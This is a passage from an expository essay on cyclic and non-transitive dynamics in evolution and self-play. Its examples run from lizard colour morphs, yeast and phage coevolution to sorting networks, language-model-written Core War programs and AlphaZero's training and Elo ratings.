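The last bracket equals half the sum of (x − y)², (y − z)² and (z − x)², so it is positive everywhere except at equal thirds, where it is 0. The sign of w − l settles the rest:

- If w exceeds l, the product keeps rising and the population spirals in to equal thirds.
- If w equals l, the product never changes and the population goes round a closed loop.
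- If l exceeds w, the product keeps falling and the population spirals out.

Near the centre, with w = 2 and l = 1, each cycle cuts the population's distance from equal thirds to about 30% of its previous value. With w = 1.1 and l = 1, each cycle cuts it only to about 84%, so a population could cycle for decades before anyone noticed that it was settling.

As the population spirals outward, it passes ever closer to the states "all rock", "all paper" and "all scissors" and stays near each for longer. *Biological Evolution and Statistical Physics* describes this process as ending with a single surviving strategy. In the equation, no share ever reaches exactly 0, but a real population consists of whole animals, and eventually the last member of a type dies. If paper disappears first, no remaining type beats rock, and rock replaces scissors.

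When w equals l, the mean fitness is 0 in every state. Each type spreads when it does better than average and declines when it does worse, so the shares cycle forever, but selection never raises the mean. When l exceeds w, the mean fitness is lowest at equal thirds and highest when only one type is present. A population that spirals outward therefore spends more and more of its time at high mean fitness as it comes closer to losing its diversity. Even when w exceeds l, the mean fitness can dip as the population moves towards equal thirds. In that case the product of the shares rises steadily, although no individual lizard benefits from a higher product.

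The closed loop is the single-population version of the recurrence that Mertikopoulos and colleagues proved for two players. Their theorem covers almost all starting points, but a population playing against itself corresponds to two players whose strategies are always identical, and these starting points are rare enough that they could all be exceptions. *From Darwin to Poincaré and von Neumann* (Boone and Piliouras, 2019) covers this case, showing that rock-paper-scissors with w = l is exactly periodic. As in the xy game, the time average converges, here to equal thirds, so a census averaged over many laps would look the same as a census of a population that had settled there.

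Exact loops are fragile, because w = l is a borderline case and real populations depart from the equation in other ways. Side-blotched lizards mostly live for one year, so their shares change in yearly jumps. Suppose a type's fitness is 1 plus some fraction of its payoff, and each generation multiplies its share by its fitness divided by the mean. With w = l, the mean is 1 and the three fitnesses also average 1. The product of three positive numbers that average 1 is less than 1 unless all three are 1, so xyz falls every generation and the population spirals out. Yearly jumps can also overcome a slight inward pull. With w = 1.1, l = 1 and half the payoff added to fitness, small deviations from equal thirds grow by about 3.6% per generation.

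Chance has a similar effect. *Stochastic evolutionary game dynamics* (2008) explains that in a finite population with w = l, random births and deaths make the closed loops unstable, and the population drifts towards the edge. Mutation counteracts the loss of types by reintroducing rare ones. *Nonlinear Dynamics of the Rock-Paper-Scissors Game with Mutations* (2015) analyses a replicator equation in which each type mutates into the other two. That model can have a stable mixture or a stable limit cycle, which is a loop the population returns to after a small disturbance. In the basic equation, by contrast, each disturbance moves the population permanently to a different closed loop.

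### A population that would settle if conditions held still

Smithsonian Magazine's *The Lizards That Live Rock-Paper-Scissors* gives the popular picture, in which the dominant type changes every few years. But by 2000, Kelly Zamudio and Sinervo had already studied the mating strategies again and found, according to Genome Biology's *Rock, paper, scissors, lizard* (2000), that the three can coexist stably because each has an advantage over one rival and a weakness against the other.

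*Evolutionary games, climate and the generation of diversity* (Friedman, Magnani and colleagues, 2017) drew on far more data. Sinervo, one of the authors, had continued the census near Los Banos, California, which gave an unbroken record of throat colours from 1990 to 2013. As an experiment, the researchers had also stocked three other outcrops in 1999 with the offspring of laboratory crosses, giving each outcrop an excess of a different colour. By their estimate, orange made up 52% of the colour variants in "Orange World", blue 44% in "Blue World" and yellow 56% in "Yellow World". If each population went through its own cycle, the four should have stayed at different points in it.

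Earlier estimates of the payoffs were based on which males sired offspring. Friedman and colleagues instead inferred the payoffs from the yearly shares. They modelled each year's shares by applying the replicator equation to the previous year's shares and allowing for random sampling error. They then searched for the three-by-three payoff matrix that made the observed shares most likely. Fitness measured this way reflects everything that affects how many sons survive to adulthood. A fuller version of the model also let each payoff vary with summer heat and population density.

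The new estimates confirmed that yellow does best among orange males, blue among yellow males, and orange among blue males. But in each case, males of the common colour do worst. In ordinary rock-paper-scissors, a draw against one's own type is better than a defeat, and the earlier estimates had shown this pattern in the lizards. In the new matrix, a male does worse among males of his own colour than among the males that beat him. Friedman and colleagues suggest that young males of the common type may survive less often, or that females may prefer rare males.

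This greatly changes the path. If the payoff against one's own type is 0, the "loss" l in the formula above is now negative, since even the losing match has a positive payoff, and w − l is large. In a symmetrical example with payoffs of 2 for the match a type wins, 1 for the match it loses and 0 against itself, each yearly step multiplies a small deviation from equal thirds by about 0.58, so three generations remove about four fifths of it. For the real, less symmetrical matrix, Friedman and colleagues calculate a "powerful interior attractor" at 38% orange, 40% blue and 22% yellow. At average heat and density, a population that started near one corner, with each type at 10% or more, would reach this mixture to within sampling error in five to eight years at most.

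The lizards nevertheless oscillate, with a period of four to five years. Friedman and colleagues attribute this to changing conditions. They measured summer heat as the number of hours the air was above 37.4 °C, the lizards' preferred body temperature, and found that heat and density shift the equilibrium greatly from year to year. In many years the equilibrium lies on an edge of the triangle of possible mixtures, where one type would risk dying out locally if those conditions lasted. They describe the population as chasing "an erratic moving target". Weather also explains why the four populations synchronised within ten generations, since the same hot or cool summer pushed all of them in similar directions.

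The cycle is therefore more like a damped oscillation, disturbed each year by the weather, than the endless loop popularly described. Selection between the colours sets the direction of the cycle, but without the yearly disturbances it would die away within a decade. Changes in both the population and the weather shift the target.

Fowler's claim that selection here is non-conservative still holds after this correction. Let W_yo be the payoff of yellow among orange, and so on. Adding the same amount to every type's payoff among orange changes nothing, because the replicator equation only compares types with one another. If the payoffs came from a single potential function, adjustments of this kind could make the matrix symmetric, and W_yo + W_ob + W_by would equal W_bo + W_yb + W_oy. But yellow does better than blue among orange, orange does better than yellow among blue, and blue does better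 than orange among yellow, so the first sum is larger. Selection therefore has a rotational component that no potential function can produce, along with an inward pull strong enough to overcome it.

The fuller model has 25 free parameters by a simple count, estimated from only about 65 year-to-year changes in the four populations. The main results held up under several alternative versions of the model. As a further check, Friedman and colleagues used local heat to predict the colour mixture across the species' range, and the predictions were significantly related to the observed shares of all three colours. They attribute the loss of yellow in many northern populations to short, cool seasons, because yellow males father most of their offspring late in the season.

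### Two gene variants and three throat colours

All this work assumed that lizards inherit their throat colour through three variants of one gene, for orange, blue and yellow. Corl, Guzman and colleagues (2026), in *The genetics, evolution, and maintenance of a biological rock-paper-scissors game*, found only two variants. They compared the genomes of 44 orange and 45 blue males, which differed clearly in a single region, next to a gene called SPR. SPR helps make both pigments and chemical messengers such as dopamine and adrenaline, so it could link throat colour to behaviour.

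The region comes in two versions, O and B, and each lizard has two copies. All 44 orange males had two copies of O, while 42 of the 45 blue males had at least one B. The other three blue males may have been recorded wrongly in the field. Corl and colleagues found no third version in 20 yellow males. All 10 with a light blue throat patch carried a B, as did 6 of the 10 with entirely yellow throats. The patched kind made up 77% of yellow males over 23 years of fieldwork, so the researchers estimate that about 91% of yellow males carry a B and are genetically like blue ones.

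Their explanation is developmental plasticity, meaning the same genes can produce different adults depending on circumstances. A male with a B turns blue if he wins a territory and becomes a yellow sneaker if he doesn't. Earlier fieldwork had shown that some yellow males turn blue late in the season, usually when a territory becomes vacant. The direct evidence is weaker for yellow than for orange and blue. Tests across the whole genome found no other gene for yellow, but they could have missed one with a modest effect. *The genetics, evolution, and maintenance of a biological rock-paper-scissors game* (2025), the data set published with the paper, lists only 10 yellow males among 99 whole-genome samples. An experiment would be hard because males don't develop their colours in captivity.

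Corl and colleagues also tested the idea against 14 years of the field counts published by Friedman and colleagues. If blue and yellow males share their genes, both should be common in the same years. If the three colours are separate variants, each should be slightly rarer when another is common. The shares of blue and yellow rose and fell together (P = 0.032), and blue was rare when orange was common (P = 0.001). The negative relation with orange is weaker evidence than its P value suggests, since the shares must add up to 1. The positive relation between blue and yellow is stronger evidence, although it rests on 14 points and corresponds to a correlation of only about 0.57.

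Corl and colleagues write that earlier models of the colour game, including the one by Friedman and colleagues, used an incorrect genetic model. They don't work out how this affects the 2017 payoff matrix, but it could plausibly make the matrix misleading. If males become yellow according to how many territories are free, an unusually high share of yellow in one year will tend to fall the next year without any selection against yellow. In a model that assumes yellow is inherited, this drop would look like yellow doing badly among yellow, so part of the finding that each type is its own worst reply may come from plasticity. The population would still tend to return to a mixture, but partly because of plasticity rather than selection.

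### Whether the new model settles or cycles

In the simplest version of the new model, a fixed proportion of B carriers becomes yellow in every generation, and the payoffs come from earlier studies of territories and paternity. The two gene variants settle at a stable mixture for a wide range of these proportions. If too few males become yellow, orange takes over, because only yellow males, the sneakers, do well against it.

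The two-variant model also preserves diversity better than the old three-variant model. Corl and colleagues added random drift and ran 1,000 trials of 1,000 generations each. With 100 lizards, the three-variant model lost a variant in 91% of trials, while the two-variant model with 40% yellow lost one in 3%. A version in which the proportions of blue and yellow adjust to the number of orange males never lost one. With 30% to 60% yellow, the two-variant model did better at every population size. With 70% to 80%, it did better only in small populations. The proportion estimated from field counts is 64%, near the upper limit of the safer range. The result fits the history of the colours, which have persisted for millions of years even though the species has lost the three-colour system eight times in different places.

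Some versions of the model cycle. One calculates the division at which blue and yellow males would do equally well, then shifts it so that 30% more of them become blue. With payoffs based on territory overlap, this produces cycles of six generations, close to the five-year cycles in the field. The three-variant model takes 44 generations per cycle. The match is suggestive at best, because the 30% shift is an assumption and other versions of the same model settle.

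The new genetics also limits how a cycle can arise. Corl and colleagues don't make this argument, but it follows from having only two variants. If p is the frequency of O, the frequency of B is 1 − p, so the genetic state is a point on a line. If p changes smoothly, at a rate that depends only on its current value, it can't cycle. It would have to rise through some value and later fall through the same value, but the rate at that value can't be both positive and negative. Rock-paper-scissors payoffs alone therefore can't make two gene variants cycle, however strong the payoffs are. Any such motion on a line also has a height map, which is the running total of the rate from 0 up to p. In this simplified case, the lizards' genetic evolution would therefore be conservative, and Fowler's example would have no rotation.

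A cycle then needs overshoot between generations, a delay, or outside disturbances. The lizards breed in yearly steps, so p can overshoot its balance point, just as an optimiser that takes too long a step jumps across a valley. If p is 0.10 above that point one year and 0.12 below it the next, the swings will grow until something limits them. Overshoot probably causes the six-generation cycle, because that version of the model has no random drift and recalculates the proportion of yellow males each generation. Noise may contribute to the cycle in another version, which the data set describes as a simulation of 300 lizards with random drift.

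In a related remark, Friedman and colleagues had said that games with two strategies in a single population were unlikely to cycle unless population density is involved. Female side-blotched lizards also have colour types, and selection on them depends on how crowded the population is. Corl and colleagues list this density-dependent selection and the climate as further possible causes of the cycles. If crowding changes which colour does best and the colours in turn affect crowding, the state again has two coordinates, colour frequency and density, and the population can cycle without overshoot or noise.

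## Microbes and programs tested against their own ancestors

Researchers studying the lizards could not make the males of 1991 compete with those of 1995, so they had to infer payoffs from field counts. Many microbes survive freezing, and a computer can store every program it has run, so researchers can keep samples from each stage of an evolutionary process. They can later test a population against its own ancestors, or against earlier and later generations of an opponent.

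### How to read the results

Suppose a learning program has gone through five versions, and each version beats the one before it in 67% of games. The two tables below use made-up figures to show how games between non-consecutive versions could turn out. Each number is the percentage of games that the version on the left wins against the version at the top. The first table shows an arms race, in which the newer version's odds of winning double for each version it is ahead.

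| Arms race | v1 | v2 | v3 | v4 | v5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| v1 | 50 | 33 | 20 | 11 | 6 |
| v2 | 67 | 50 | 33 | 20 | 11 |
| v3 | 80 | 67 | 50 | 33 | 20 |
| v4 | 89 | 80 | 67 | 50 | 33 |
| v5 | 94 | 89 | 80 | 67 | 50 |

In the second table, the versions go round a cycle of four.

| Cycle | v1 | v2 | v3 | v4 | v5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| v1 | 50 | 33 | 50 | 67 | 50 |
| v2 | 67 | 50 | 33 | 50 | 67 |
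| v3 | 50 | 67 | 50 | 33 | 50 |
| v4 | 33 | 50 | 67 | 50 | 33 |
| v5 | 50 | 33 | 50 | 67 | 50 |

The tables show the same results wherever a version plays itself or its immediate neighbour. Testing each version only against the previous one would therefore give a win rate of 67% every time in both cases. The tables differ when distant versions play each other. In the arms race, a version does better the older its opponent is. In the cycle, version 4 loses to version 1, and version 5 has the same results as version 1.

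Biologists use time-shift experiments to study two species that evolve against each other. They take one species from a single moment and expose it to samples of the other from the past, the same moment and the future. *Phage-driven coevolution reveals trade-off between antibiotic and phage resistance in Salmonella anatum* gives the usual rule for interpreting the results. If resistance or infectivity rises steadily from past to present to future, the two species are in an arms race. A peak or dip points to fluctuating selection, in which types become common, lose their advantage and may later return.

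A later microbe may also do better because it has adapted to the food and temperature in the laboratory. *Community Complexity Does Not Weaken Pairwise Coevolution in a Soil Bacterial Community* also let each of its two species of soil bacteria evolve alone and put those lines through the same test, to separate this effect from adaptation to an opponent.

### A yeast that loses to its ancestor

Gregory Lang and his colleagues grew about 600 asexual populations of baker's yeast for 1,000 generations, at ten generations a day, and froze samples along the way. In one population, a cell line from generation 1,000 unexpectedly lost in direct competition with its ancestor. To find out why, Buskirk, Rokes and Lang revived clones from generations 0, 335 and 1,000 and had them compete in pairs for 50 generations, starting from several proportions of the two (*Adaptive evolution of nontransitive fitness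 in yeast*, 2020).

The clone from generation 335 was 3.8% fitter per generation than the ancestor, and the clone from generation 1,000 was 1.2% fitter per generation than the one from generation 335. Over 50 generations, the first advantage multiplies the ratio of later to earlier cells by about 6.7, and the second multiplies it by about 1.8. Yet the generation-1,000 clone often lost to the ancestor, and could win only if it made up a large enough share of the starting mixture. If the gains had added up, it would have been about 5.0% fitter than the ancestor, and its ratio to the ancestor would have grown about twelvefold over 50 generations.

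The cause was a virus that lives inside the yeast. The ancestral virus carries the gene for a toxin that kills yeast cells that aren't immune to it. Infected cells are immune because the toxin's precursor protects them. By generation 335, the yeast no longer produced the toxin but was still immune. By generation 1,000, it had lost its immunity too. This was no disadvantage against its recent ancestors, which made no toxin, but it left the yeast vulnerable to the original population. The result depends on the starting proportions because a larger share of ancestral cells releases more toxin.

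Buskirk and colleagues confirmed this by curing the ancestor of its virus. The clone from generation 1,000 was 4.3% fitter than the cured ancestor, whatever the starting proportions of the two, close to the sum of the two separate gains. They also put the virus from generation 335 into the cured ancestor and found no significant effect on fitness. The yeast's early gain had therefore come from mutations in its own genome, and losing the toxin had not helped it.

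The toxin disappeared because viruses competed inside each cell. A yeast cell contains around a hundred virus particles, and a variant that spreads faster within the cell can take over even if it doesn't benefit the yeast. To test this, the researchers made cells containing both the original virus and a mutant that produced no toxin. They then regrew each line from a single cell seven times in a row, which left little room for competition between cells. Every line lost its ability to kill. The researchers suggest that the same competition between viruses later removed the immunity, because without the toxin there was no selection to keep it.

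Although the three clones have a cyclic pattern of wins, the population didn't cycle. Among 142 populations started from the same ancestor, about half had lost some or all of their killing ability by generation 1,000, and about 10% had lost both killing and immunity. The researchers never saw either ability return. Even if a few ancestral cells got back into the last population, they would probably die out, because the ancestor wins only when it is common enough to release plenty of toxin.

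*Failure to progress* (Greig and Ono, 2021), a commentary on the experiment, describes it as confirming that natural selection can sometimes reduce fitness. That is true if fitness means success against the original ancestor, but each later clone was fitter than the one before it. Lang goes further in *Evolution's game of rock-paper-scissors* (2021), a press release from Lehigh, his university, and says the result implies that direction and progress in evolution "may be illusory". The experiment with the cured ancestor doesn't support so broad a conclusion, because removing the virus revealed a lasting gain from the yeast's own mutations.

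Competition tests revealed the reversal in only one population, and Buskirk and colleagues know of no other confirmed case along a direct line of descent. Paquin and Adams had reported one in yeast decades earlier, with four successive takeovers by new mutants in 245 generations in one set of populations. Buskirk and colleagues doubt this because even the strongest known mutation in those conditions would need at least 150 generations to take over a population of that size. They think Paquin and Adams had compared cousins living at the same time. Fitness differences between such strains are often not additive. *Frequency-dependent fitness effects are ubiquitous* reports that they typically deviated from the predicted sum by around 20 percentage points in several strain combinations. Such a deviation can change the size of an advantage without reversing it.

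### Bacteria and viruses from different times

The yeast virus incidentally affected competition between its hosts, whereas a phage, a virus that infects bacteria, is in direct conflict with its host, so each side's success depends on the other's latest adaptation. In *Antagonistic coevolution between a bacterium and a bacteriophage*, Buckling and Rainey (2002) let the bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens* and a phage called Φ2 evolve together through repeated transfers to fresh medium, with about seven bacterial generations per transfer.

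*Host–parasite coevolution and patterns of adaptation across time and space* (Gandon, Buckling and colleagues, 2008) reports that phages from two transfers earlier infected a given population of bacteria less well than phages from the same time, while phages from two transfers later infected it better. The pattern was still consistent with an arms race in samples up to 30 transfers apart, or about 210 bacterial generations. Over time, the bacteria resisted more kinds of phage and the phages infected more kinds of bacteria.

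In longer experiments, the arms race slowed. Hall and colleagues (2011), in *Host-parasite coevolutionary arms races give way to fluctuating selection*, combined infection tests on the same two species with genetic data on the phage's tail fibre, which plays a part in infection. They found that fluctuating selection on individual types of bacteria and phage continued and became more important as the arms race slowed. *Factors Affecting Phage–Bacteria Coevolution Dynamics* describes the same change in a study of this system that ran for sixty rounds (about 420 generations, assuming seven per round).

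Hall and colleagues attribute the slowdown to the increasing growth penalty of being a generalist. If each additional kind of phage a bacterium resists makes it grow a little more slowly, broad resistance is an advantage at first, while the penalty is small. Later, a bacterium that resists only the most common phages can outgrow one that resists them all. Phages that infect this specialist then become common, and its advantage disappears. *What Can Phages Tell Us about Host-Pathogen Coevolution?* points out that some populations contained phages that could infect every host tested and bacteria that could resist every phage, yet average resistance and infectivity levelled off at intermediate values. The mutations were therefore available but evidently not advantageous enough to spread everywhere. This counts against another possible explanation for the slowdown, that the species had run out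 of useful mutations.

If the arms race ends because its adaptations reduce fitness in other ways, richer conditions should prolong it. Lopez Pascua, Hall and colleagues (2014), in *Higher resources decrease fluctuating selection during host–parasite coevolution*, tested this by varying the nutrients available to bacteria and viruses. With more nutrients, coevolution between the same two species shifted from fluctuating selection towards an arms race.

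A short experiment can also make fluctuating selection look like an arms race. Gandon and colleagues show why with a model in which hosts and parasites each have two types, and each parasite type infects one host type. The frequencies of the types rise and fall in regular waves, with the parasites lagging behind the hosts. If each sample comes from a single moment, the average infectivity of parasites taken D generations after the hosts is

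W(D) = ½ + aa′ cos(C − 2πD/T),

where a and a′ are the heights of the two waves, T is the length of a cycle in generations and C is the parasites' lag expressed as an angle. A negative D means that the parasites come from before the hosts.

Suppose a cycle lasts eight generations, with waves of height 0.3 and a lag of one generation, so that C = π/4. Parasites from one generation before the hosts, the same generation and one generation after have infectivities of 0.50, 0.56 and 0.59, which looks like an arms race. If the samples are four generations apart, the figures are 0.44, 0.56 and 0.44, so parasites do best against hosts of their own time. If they are eight generations apart, all three figures are 0.56 and the two species don't seem to be coevolving. Because the same cycle can produce all three patterns, a researcher who doesn't know its length needs samples at many different intervals.

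Decaestecker and colleagues revived water fleas of the genus *Daphnia* and their bacterial parasites from layers of pond sediment covering about 30 years. The parasites infected hosts from their own time better than hosts from the past or the future, which a simple arms race can't explain. In the model of Gandon and colleagues, this peak in infection appears only if the parasites lag behind the hosts by less than a quarter of a cycle and the samples are a suitable distance apart in time.

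*Co‐evolutionary dynamics between a defensive microbe and a pathogen* provides better evidence of a return to an earlier state. In this study, *Enterococcus faecalis*, a bacterium that protects its host, evolved against the pathogen *Staphylococcus aureus*. Protective bacteria from the eighth round suppressed the pathogen better than those from the fifth, as in an arms race, but so did those from the fourth. The researchers infer from these results that types common in the fourth round had become common again by the eighth, though a different set of types could in principle have performed the same way.

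### Sorting networks and their parasites

Computer scientists have used evolving opponents to improve a search. A sorting network is a fixed sequence of comparisons that puts a list of numbers in order. Each comparison checks two positions and swaps their contents if they are in the wrong order. A good network sorts every list with as few comparisons as possible. For lists of 16 numbers, the best design made by hand, from 1969, uses 60 comparisons.

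Hillis (1990), in *Co-evolving Parasites Improve Simulated Evolution as an Optimization Procedure*, bred sorting networks on a parallel computer. At first he scored each network by the share of test lists it sorted correctly. Most networks could soon sort most of the lists, so the tests hardly distinguished good networks from better ones. The search also got stuck on designs that no small change could improve.

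Hillis then let the test lists evolve too. Each "parasite" was a group of lists that scored well when the network it tested failed to sort them. Once the networks could handle one group, harder groups spread, and networks that had scored well no longer did. Hillis reported that the parasites kept the search from getting stuck at local maxima. His best network without them used 65 comparisons, and his best with them used 61, one more than the design from 1969.

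The moving target was only an aid here, because the sorting task had a fixed standard. A network that correctly sorts all 65,536 possible lists of 16 zeros and ones will sort any list of 16 numbers, so Hillis could check whether a network worked regardless of its score against the parasites. Most contests between evolving opponents have no such independent check.

### Loss of gradient, forgetting and cycling

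Cliff and Miller (1995) warned in *Tracking the Red Queen* that the most obvious measure, each side's score against its current opponent, can hide progress. Their title refers to the Red Queen in *Through the Looking-Glass*, who tells Alice that she must keep running to stay in the same place. If two opponents improve equally fast, each keeps winning half its games, just as it would if both stood still or cycled. In the two tables above, every version wins 50% of its games against itself, although only one table shows any overall improvement. Cliff and Miller proposed testing current individuals against opponents from earlier generations instead.

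Watson and Pollack (2001), in *Coevolutionary dynamics in a minimal substrate*, studied the problem in games where the players are numbers. In the simplest game, the larger number wins. Each player's true quality is visible, so researchers can compare it with the player's score against its opponents. This lets them distinguish three failures that all look like a lack of progress but have different causes.

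Loss of gradient occurs when the opponents no longer distinguish better players from worse ones. Suppose one population contains numbers from 50 to 60 and its opponents are all below 10. The stronger population wins every game, so a 60 scores no better than a 50, and a 9 likewise scores no better than a 1. Selection then cannot favour higher numbers in either population. If most random mutations lower a number, the stronger population will get worse while still winning all its games. Hillis's first test lists had become too easy in the same way. Parasites that defeated every network would also cause a loss of gradient, and one remedy is to reward parasites most when they defeat some networks but not others.

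Forgetting is the loss of a skill because a population's current opponents don't test it. Suppose a player has separate skills for attack and defence, and all its current opponents rely on defence. Mutations that damage the player's own defence then don't affect its results, so they accumulate. The player may later lose to an old opponent that attacks. The yeast's lost immunity is a biological example. Gandon and colleagues describe another possible example in a patient with chronic hepatitis C. In 1991, the patient's blood contained antibodies that neutralised the virus strain of 1990 but none that neutralised the strain of 1977.

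Forgetting can happen even if one player could be best at everything. A yeast clone with the mutations of generation 1,000 and working immunity should beat the clones from generations 0 and 335 and do as well as the one from generation 1,000, because Buskirk and colleagues found that carrying the virus does not detectably reduce fitness. A cyclic game may have no such all-round winner. Keeping old opponents in the test can preserve a skill that would otherwise be forgotten, but it can't produce an all-round winner in a game like rock-paper-scissors, where every move loses to another.

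Cycling can even make players worse while every new version beats the last. In one simple game, each player is a pair of numbers. Two players are compared only on the number where they are closer together, and the player with the higher value wins. The player (3, 6) beats (5, 5), because they differ by two on the first number and by one on the second, and 6 is greater than 5. The player (4, 4) then beats (3, 6), because they are closer on the first number and 4 is greater than 3. But (4, 4) is worse than (5, 5) on both numbers and loses to it. A researcher who compared each version only with the previous one would have recorded steady improvement from (5, 5) to (4, 4).

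### Language models that write fighting programs

Core War, a programming game from 1984, allows the same tests on a much larger scale. Programs called warriors share the memory of a simulated computer, typically a ring of 8,000 cells, and the last one running wins. The memory doesn't separate instructions from data, so a warrior can overwrite an opponent's code with an instruction that terminates it. Some warriors scatter such instructions through the memory, some make many copies of themselves, and others search for an opponent's code before attacking.

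In *Digital Red Queen*, Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026) used a language model, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini, to write warriors and modify their code. Battles in the simulator determined which programs survived. To stop the search from settling too early on one approach, the system sorted warriors by how much memory they touched and how many parallel processes they started, and kept the best one of each kind. Dharna and colleagues had earlier used language models to write competing policies for simpler games, including one between a pursuer and an evader.

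Kumar and colleagues first gave the search a fixed target, evolving a separate opponent for each of 294 warriors written by people. Of these human-written warriors, 89.1% lost to at least one evolved warrior, and 96.3% lost to or tied with at least one. But most evolved warriors had specialised in beating a single opponent, and on average each defeated or tied with only 27.9% of the human-written ones.

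The researchers then made the target move. Each of 96 runs started from a different human-written warrior. In the first round, the system evolved a warrior to beat this opponent. In each later round, it evolved another to beat the champions of previous rounds, which stayed unchanged. The number of past champions a new warrior had to face, K, varied between experiments. With K = 1, it faced only the latest champion, and with K = 10 it faced up to ten.

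To measure cycling, Kumar and colleagues counted sets of three champions that defeat one another in a circle. The total across all runs fell by 77% when K rose from 1 to 10. In every such set, the newest champion loses to one of the two older ones, so there would be no cycles if each new champion defeated all its predecessors one against one. A larger pool should help because, with K = 10, a new warrior has to survive in a battle that includes the champion from two rounds earlier, whereas with K = 1 it isn't penalised for losing to that champion.

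The larger pool could reduce cycles in Core War because some warriors can handle several kinds of opponent at once, though about a quarter of the cycles remained. No single move in rock-paper-scissors can do this, so a large pool won't remove cycles from every game. As the yeast clones illustrate, a cyclic set of three also doesn't show that a run returned to an earlier program.

Kumar and colleagues also tested the champions against a fixed panel of 317 human-written warriors. The average share of the panel that a champion defeated or tied with rose over the rounds for every value of K. Even runs with K = 1, which faced only the latest champion, improved by this measure while producing many cycles. One possible reason is that every round began with all the earlier champions available as starting material, so these runs could reuse code from older champions they no longer had to defeat. Kumar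 and colleagues give the example of one of the strongest warriors, which defeated 80% of the panel.

The champions' results against the panel also changed less from round to round as the runs went on. The method itself causes part of this slowing. When each new warrior faces all previous champions, the newest champion is one of two opponents in the second round but one of ten in the tenth. The target therefore changes less each round, and a search may appear to settle only because its target has almost stopped moving.

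More surprisingly, champions from independent runs that started with different warriors became more alike in how they performed against the human panel, although their code stayed just as varied. Kumar and colleagues compare this to eyes that evolved independently in different animals. The tendency was weak and appeared only in statistics across many runs. The curve they fitted to the data implies that full convergence would take an exponential number of rounds.

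## Backgammon, chess and Go: self-play that kept improving

Byrnes offered AlphaZero as a counterexample to Fowler, but he noted that its convergence to very strong play through self-play is "an interesting observation rather than an a priori theoretical requirement of the setup". AlphaZero plays against its own latest version. The agent in the disc game does the same, and it goes round in a circle even though each new version beats the one before. Playing against the latest version therefore doesn't by itself rule out cycling in a chess program.

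### How AlphaZero trains

AlphaZero, which the AI company DeepMind built, has one neural network with two outputs. For any position, the network assigns a probability to each legal move and predicts the result on a scale from −1 (a loss) to 1 (a win). As Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) describe in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, the network starts with random weights and improves by repeating a loop:

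1. Before each move, the program runs 800 simulations from the current position. Each simulation follows a line of moves until it reaches a position that the search has not yet examined. On the way it favours moves that the network rates as likely, moves that have led to good positions so far, and moves that it has rarely tried. The network evaluates the new position, and the program uses that value to update its estimate of every move on the line.
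2. The share of simulations that went through each move becomes a new set of probabilities, from which the program chooses its move. It plays both sides in this way until the game ends.
3. Training adjusts the network so that its move probabilities come closer to the search's shares, and its predictions come closer to the actual results.
4. The updated network plays the next games.

Suppose the network gives move A a probability of 60% and move B 40%, and predicts a result of 0.2. The search then runs 200 simulations through A and 600 through B, and the player wins. Training pushes the two probabilities towards the search's shares, 25% and 75%, and the prediction towards 1, the value of a win. It does this by minimising (z − v)² − Σ π log p, plus a small penalty on large weights, where p is the network's probabilities, π the search's shares, v the prediction and z the result. In this example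 the first term is (1 − 0.2)², or 0.64.

The search looks for good replies for both sides, so a trap that works only against a careless reply scores lower once the simulations find the right one. This makes the training different from simply learning to beat the latest opponent.

AlphaGo Zero, an earlier program that played only Go, generated all its training games with its best network so far. A newly trained network replaced that one only after winning 55% of a match between the two. AlphaZero dropped this test and always uses its latest network. The test protects against adopting a worse network, but it can't prevent cycling, because every version in the four-version cycle tabulated earlier would pass.

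Silver and colleagues tracked AlphaZero's Elo rating over 700,000 training steps and compared it with the ratings of leading programs: Stockfish in chess, Elmo in shogi (Japanese chess), and two versions of AlphaGo in Go. AlphaZero's rating passed Stockfish's after about 300,000 steps and Elmo's after about 110,000. In Go, after about 165,000 steps, it passed the version of AlphaGo that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol.

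AlphaZero then played 100 games against each of three programs. Against Stockfish it won 28 and drew 72. It won 90, drew 2 and lost 8 against Elmo, and beat a version of AlphaGo Zero by 60 to 40. These scores correspond to Elo leads of about 100, 400 and 70 points. AlphaZero examined about 80,000 chess positions a second, compared with about 70 million for Stockfish. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on games and reinforcement learning, calls AlphaZero the first program to show that one general design could also be strong.

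### Elo ratings and cycles

The Elo system gives each player a single rating. If A's rating is d points above B's, the formula predicts that A will average 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)) points per game, counting a win as one point and a draw as half. A player with a 120-point lead is therefore expected to average about two thirds of a point per game. The player with the higher rating is always the favourite, so no three ratings can make A the favourite against B, B against C and C against A. Sanjaya, Wang and Yang (2021) point out in *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess* that a game whose results follow this formula is purely transitive.

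If three programs beat one another in a circle, each winning 70% of its games against the next, and every pair plays equally often, the best fit gives all three the same rating. The formula then predicts 50% for every pairing, so the ratings don't show the cycle.

Ratings can even make the four-version cycle look like progress. If each version is rated only on its games against the previous one, winning two thirds of them puts it about 120 points higher. The fifth version, which is identical to the first, is then rated 482 points above it. With that gap, the expected score against the first version is 94%, but the actual score will be 50%.

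AlphaZero's results are better evidence than this, because Stockfish, Elmo and the older AlphaGo programs did not change as it trained. A program that only cycled through strategies would not have overtaken them all and stayed ahead. But the ratings don't show whether each AlphaZero network could beat all its predecessors, and they are little help in predicting how AlphaZero would do against an opponent trained specifically to beat it.

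### Perfect play and two claims about reaching it

Chess, shogi and Go, unlike rock-paper-scissors, are games of perfect information, in which the players take turns and both see the whole position. If the rules also ensure that every game ends, each player has an optimal policy that needs no randomness.

The best move in every position can be found by calculating backward from the end of the game. The rules give the result of every final position. A position whose moves all lead to final positions takes the value of the best move for the player whose turn it is. Repeating this step gives a value to every earlier position, back to the opening. In games with dice, the calculation also averages over the possible rolls. Schmid (2021) explains in *Search in Imperfect Information Games* that choosing the best move at every position produces a Nash equilibrium. A player who follows this policy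 and takes each side equally often can't lose on average to anyone.

Self-play in such a game can therefore settle on perfect play, which has zero exploitability and does not depend on who is currently playing. Among weaker players, however, the most useful improvement may still depend on the opponent.

Backward calculation works if a computer can work through enough of the game's positions. It is easy for noughts and crosses, and people have used it to build endgame databases for chess positions with up to seven pieces. *Learning to Play* puts the number of positions at 10⁴⁷ for chess and 10⁷¹ for shogi. At Stockfish's 70 million positions per second, visiting every chess position once would take about 4.5 × 10³¹ years.

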